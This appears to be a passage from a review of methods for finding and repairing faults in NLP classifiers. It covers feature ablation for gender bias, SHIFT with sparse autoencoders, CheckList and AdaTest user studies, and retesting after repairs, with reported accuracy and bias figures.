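The first repair was to a network that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers switched off about 11 features based on the workers' answers. A measure of how far the network's false positive rates differ between the sexes then fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. The workers had left some features on because those features mixed gender with the job. One, for example, responded to "she supervises nursing students". One annotator then switched off every feature with gendered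 words, which reduced the bias further. The network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

The second repair was to a network that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts and had learned to recognise the names of people who posted often. Switching off about 14 features lowered its F1 score on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised its score on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

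On a dataset of abusive tweets, following the workers' judgements increased the network's gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers naturally called these relevant. Switching off the 18 of 30 features with a gendered word mostly reversed the increase but lowered F1 by 4 points. Judging whether a phrase is relevant to a task doesn't tell people how the classifier will behave without it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues discovered the increase in bias only because they measured it again afterwards.

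They also warn that the method scales badly. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and a single feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful.

### Switching off concepts

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve that second problem by making each feature stand for one concept. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them in a repair method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse was female, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender. They identified 67 features that influenced its predictions, using gradients to estimate the effect of switching each one off. They then read examples of what activated each feature and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

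The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's sex, where 50% means no connection.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Prediction matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 concepts switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
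| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which automates SHIFT in order to compare autoencoders, scores a repair by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

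Here $A$ is accuracy on the profession. On the figures above, switching off the concepts achieves 86% of the possible improvement, and retraining brings it to 100%. The retraining used the same biased biographies, so the improvement didn't come from better data.

This is the best repair result in which people acted on explanations, but the task may make the method look better than it is. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler repair: deleting gender-related words from the biased biographies and training a classifier on what remained. That classifier reached 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for one trained on balanced data directly. The post used a different language model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that a list of words such as "she" and "his"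 would have been enough.

Deleting words requires knowing about the problem first, whereas SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. The experiment doesn't test this advantage, because the researchers who judged the concepts had planted the gender cue themselves. A stronger test would give the 67 concepts to people who didn't know about the cue. Research in this area still mostly uses this dataset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes a new way to find the concepts and reports accuracy similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's on the same biographies.

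### Finding faults without explanations

A developer can also skip explanations and try many inputs. Two user studies measured how well this works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a list of abilities that a language classifier should have, such as handling negation, names and the order of events. For each ability, the tester writes short examples with known answers. For instance, a classifier that detects duplicate questions should label "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as different.

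Eighteen people with some training in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model on this task. Six had no help, six got the list of abilities, and six got both the list and templates that generate many similar examples. The participants rated the severity of each fault from 1 to 5, and the table counts those rated 3 or higher. Another person rated the faults again, and the overall results were almost the same.

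| Help given | Tests written per person | Examples per test | Serious faults found per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which was only a guide to where to look. Unlike the cue words in the hotel-review experiment, it contained nothing about this particular model. The Microsoft team behind a mature commercial sentiment classifier also used CheckList. In a five-hour session, they wrote about 20 tests and found many faults they hadn't known about.

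*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to write test examples. The tester starts with a few examples, and GPT-3 generates dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these on the classifier and shows the tester those most likely to be failures. The tester keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 imitates in the next round. One tester moved in this way from "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier handled correctly, to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it labeled positive with 94% confidence.

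Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without a technical background found about ten times as many failures in a toxicity classifier with AdaTest as when they wrote examples by hand with live feedback. They always worked by hand first, so practice may explain some of this difference, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5. In a smaller trial, one bilingual speaker found 32 translation errors with AdaTest and 4 without it. For a system that recognises names, the counts were 16 with AdaTest and none without it.

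These figures aren't comparable to the flip rates in the hotel-review experiment, because AdaTest counts any input the model gets wrong as a failure, whereas the hotel-review participants had to preserve the content of a given text. Neither the CheckList study nor the AdaTest study gave explanations to a group of participants. Adding such a group to the CheckList study would have shown whether highlights help people find faults that a list of abilities misses. For now, a developer with a few hours has better evidence for using AdaTest than for reading attributions.

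### Attacking again

A repair can create a new fault, and the tests that found the old one may not detect it. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a sentiment classifier labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am for refugee immigration", as negative. Training on corrected examples fixed this, but the classifier then called almost everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found this new shortcut through another round of testing and removed it with more training.

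They repaired six faulty topics this way in duplicate-question detection, repeating the cycle until new failures became hard to find, which took about three rounds per topic. Accuracy on a difficult set of question pairs from another source rose from 44.4% to 53.8%. Training instead on examples from CheckList templates, with no retesting, lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%. Those examples covered the same topics, but the classifier seems to have learned the templates themselves.

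If every round uses the same tool, a classifier can learn to recognise the tool's style while keeping the fault, as Redwood suspected of its own classifier. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested this concern on a model that people had debugged with AdaTest until they could hardly find new failures. A new tool, CoDev, quickly found about five more kinds of fault for each concept, each with many failing examples.

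*UNMASK* ran a similar test of its repaired models on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. After the simpler version of the repair that had raised its score on HANS, BERT labeled between 23% and 30% of these pairs correctly, depending on the part of the collection. That is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three labels.
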